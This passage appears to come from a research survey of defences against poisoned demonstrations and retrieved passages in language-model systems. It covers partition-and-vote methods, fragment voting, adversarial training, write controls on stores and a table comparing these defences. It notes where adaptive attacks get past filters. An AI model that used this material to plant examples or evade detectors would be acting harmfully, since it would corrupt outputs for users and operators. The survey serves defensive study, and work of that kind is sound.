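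If a retriever always returns ten examples, a planted one displaces an honest one, which may have belonged to a different part. One planted item could then affect two votes, so the guarantee would require a gap of more than four. With five parts, only a unanimous vote would meet that requirement.

Voting also guarantees fewer correct answers under attack than it gives without one. Suppose each of the five parts answers correctly 80% of the time and the errors are independent. Without an attack, the majority is right 94% of the time. Guaranteeing a correct answer against one planted item requires at least four parts to be right, and that happens only 74% of the time. Real errors would be less independent, because the same model answers every time.

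### From recommenders to retrieved passages

*PORE* (2023) builds many base recommenders from random subsets of users and has them vote on which items to recommend. For a given number of fake users, it can calculate how many good recommendations each real user is certain to keep. Smaller subsets make the system more robust but less accurate. The guarantee covers only attacks that lower the general quality of recommendations. It doesn't cover attacks that promote a chosen item, which PORE leaves to future work. Those attacks are the closest match to an attacker who wants a language model to output a particular label.

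RobustRAG applies the method to retrieved text. Mohanty and colleagues write that it answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, which gives a provable limit on how many bad passages it can tolerate. This avoids the flaw in TriShieldRAG's vote, since no two answers depend on the same passage. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that the retriever must find many good passages, each sufficient to answer the question by itself, and that running the model once per passage takes a lot of computation.

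Jiao, Wei and colleagues tested RobustRAG as a baseline. With three planted passages per question, it cut the attack's success rate on Llama-2-13B from 68–74% to 20–33% across three datasets, but it made almost no difference on GPT-4o. With five planted passages among ten candidates, it failed on 62–76% of questions with Llama-2-13B, though honest passages were no longer a majority in that test.

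RAGPart moves the vote into the retriever and protects against text hidden in part of a document. It cuts each document into N fragments, computes a vector for each, and averages the vectors over every combination of k fragments. Each combination produces its own list of results, and the retriever returns the documents that appear on the most lists. With five fragments taken three at a time, there are ten combinations. If two fragments are poisoned, three combinations contain both, six contain one and one contains neither. Pathmanathan and colleagues assume that averaging dilutes a single poisoned fragment enough to make it harmless. Under that assumption, only the three combinations with both poisoned fragments are bad, and the other seven outvote them.

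That guarantee weakens when the retriever returns several documents, because a planted document then only has to appear on enough of the lists, even if it comes first on none. RAGPart also can't stop a document that is fluent, relevant and false throughout. According to the RAGPart paper, the method needs about a sixth of the computation of a simpler version that joins the fragments before encoding them, but it still stores ten vectors for each document.

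Voting can also work on generated text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) trained 20 models on separate parts of a dataset and had them vote on every token. On a single small model, an attack that altered 10% of the data succeeded 24% to 36% of the time for two of its three targets. On the ensemble, it succeeded less than 2% of the time. However, this result covers only attacks on training data, and running 20 models takes much more compute than running one.

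No published method appears to offer such a guarantee for demonstrations in a prompt. An operator could build one by splitting the demonstrations among several smaller prompts and running the same model on each. In a two-class task, every prompt should contain both labels, because models given only one label tend to repeat it. Five prompts would need at least ten examples. Accuracy may fall only slightly on some tasks, such as trivia questions, which GPT-3 answered nearly as well with one demonstration as with a few. It would probably fall much more when the examples clarify one another, as in the ambiguous past-tense task of Bakalova and colleagues.

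### Training on attacks

Adversarial training shows a model examples of attacks so that it learns to resist them. According to the survey by Wang and colleagues, one component of a recommender often acts as the attacker by altering the data or the vectors, while the rest of the system learns to cope with the changes.

The closest equivalent for a demonstration store is to train the retriever. Kumar and colleagues used a language model to write false versions of correct passages, then trained a retriever to score each correct passage above its false version by a margin of 0.2. Attack success fell from 10.1% to 7.2% when 10% of the collection was poisoned, but rose from 6.1% to 9.1% when 5% was poisoned. Each condition had only 33 to 190 questions open to attack, so neither change is reliable evidence.

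*Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* reports a more encouraging result. Training a detector on simple paraphrases of attacks made it more robust to much stronger adaptive attacks that were not in its training data.

In-context learning can't use adversarial training directly because, as *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model* (2023) points out, it doesn't update the model's weights. *RoCoIns* (2024) instead puts clean and adversarially altered examples in the same prompt, on the hypothesis that this acts as implicit training. DARD, a similar method proposed by Yu and colleagues, adds altered examples to the pool from which the retriever selects. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that DARD improved performance and robustness. The altered examples in both methods have the right label,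 so they can teach a model to ignore typing errors or strange wording, but they help less against a natural-looking example with a false label.

### Who may write to the store

The most direct defence is to stop the attacker from adding examples. Mohanty and colleagues note that a search library such as FAISS doesn't record who owns a document or who may add one, so the surrounding system has to. For a demonstration store, the operator would need to save the account, time and original source of every record. When an agent saves text from a web page, the recorded source should be that page, not the user who asked the question. Otherwise, an attack like those Dash and colleagues tested would look like the user's own contribution.

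An operator can also limit how much each account contributes. PORE suggests that its guarantee would improve if each fake user could rate only a limited number of items, since accounts that rate many items are easy to detect. If each account could save only two records, the attacker in the memory study by Dong and colleagues would need five to eight accounts to plant the same number of records for each target. Such limits help only if new accounts are hard to create.

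Limiting how many examples each account can place in a prompt may be more useful than limiting how many it can place in the store. If a retriever selects at most one example per account and all examples score equally, an attacker would need five accounts to supply most of an eight-example prompt. A single example that closely matches the query could still decide the output. Partition and vote would cover this case if the operator put all of an account's examples in the same part. Each account could then change only one vote, however many examples it contributed, provided they didn't push honest examples out of the prompt. Nobody appears to have tested this combination on demonstrations.

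In the table, "transfers" means that the defence remains useful against planted demonstrations. This judgement is an inference where the evidence comes from documents or training data.

| Defence | Recommender form | Language-model form | Evidence | Transfers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile statistics | Flag unusual ratings, clicks or bursts | Flag unusual accounts or bursts in a store | Established for recommenders, weak on small attacks | To large stores, not to short prompts |
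| Principal components | Find fake profiles that move together | Find groups of similar records | Fails when attackers vary the profiles | Partly, to large stores |
| Perplexity and word filters | No direct equivalent | Remove improbable text or words | Catch many optimised strings, miss fluent attacks | Only against clumsy text |
| Instruction filters | No direct equivalent | Remove hidden commands | DataFilter lost most of its protection against adapted attacks | Only against commands |
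| Hub detection | Find items recommended to too many users | Scan a store for records that match too many requests | Nine of ten hubs found in ten alerts, adapted attacks untested | To stores, not to short prompts |
| Cluster filter (GuardRAG) | Find groups of similar profiles | Delete a tight group of retrieved passages | 77% → 6%, or 23% after adaptation | Doubtful, may delete the best examples |
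| Leave-one-out filter | Retrain without one user, usually too costly | Answer again without each example | 10.1% → 0% on documents, blind to coordinated items | Yes, against a single planted example |
| Layered checks (TriShieldRAG) | Combine several detectors | Check documents, rank by trust, compare models | 79% → 1%, but no benefit after adaptation | Not if every layer depends on the same examples |
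| Clean examples | Add genuine ratings | Add trusted demonstrations | 40–86% or 0–63% of lost accuracy recovered, depending on position | Yes, but the best position varies |
| Partition and vote | Combine recommenders built from subsets of users | Combine answers from separate examples or passages | Provable limits, with more computation and some loss of accuracy | Yes in principle, untested on demonstrations |
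| Fragment voting (RAGPart) | No direct equivalent | Combine searches over parts of each document | Reduced several attacks, can't stop wholly false documents | To retrieval of long examples |
| Adversarial training | Train against simulated attackers | Train the retriever or detector, or add altered examples | Mixed for retrievers, better for a detector | Partly, mainly against altered text |
| Write controls | Verify accounts and limit their ratings | Record sources and limit examples per account | Little direct measurement | Yes, if accounts are costly and sources are reliable |
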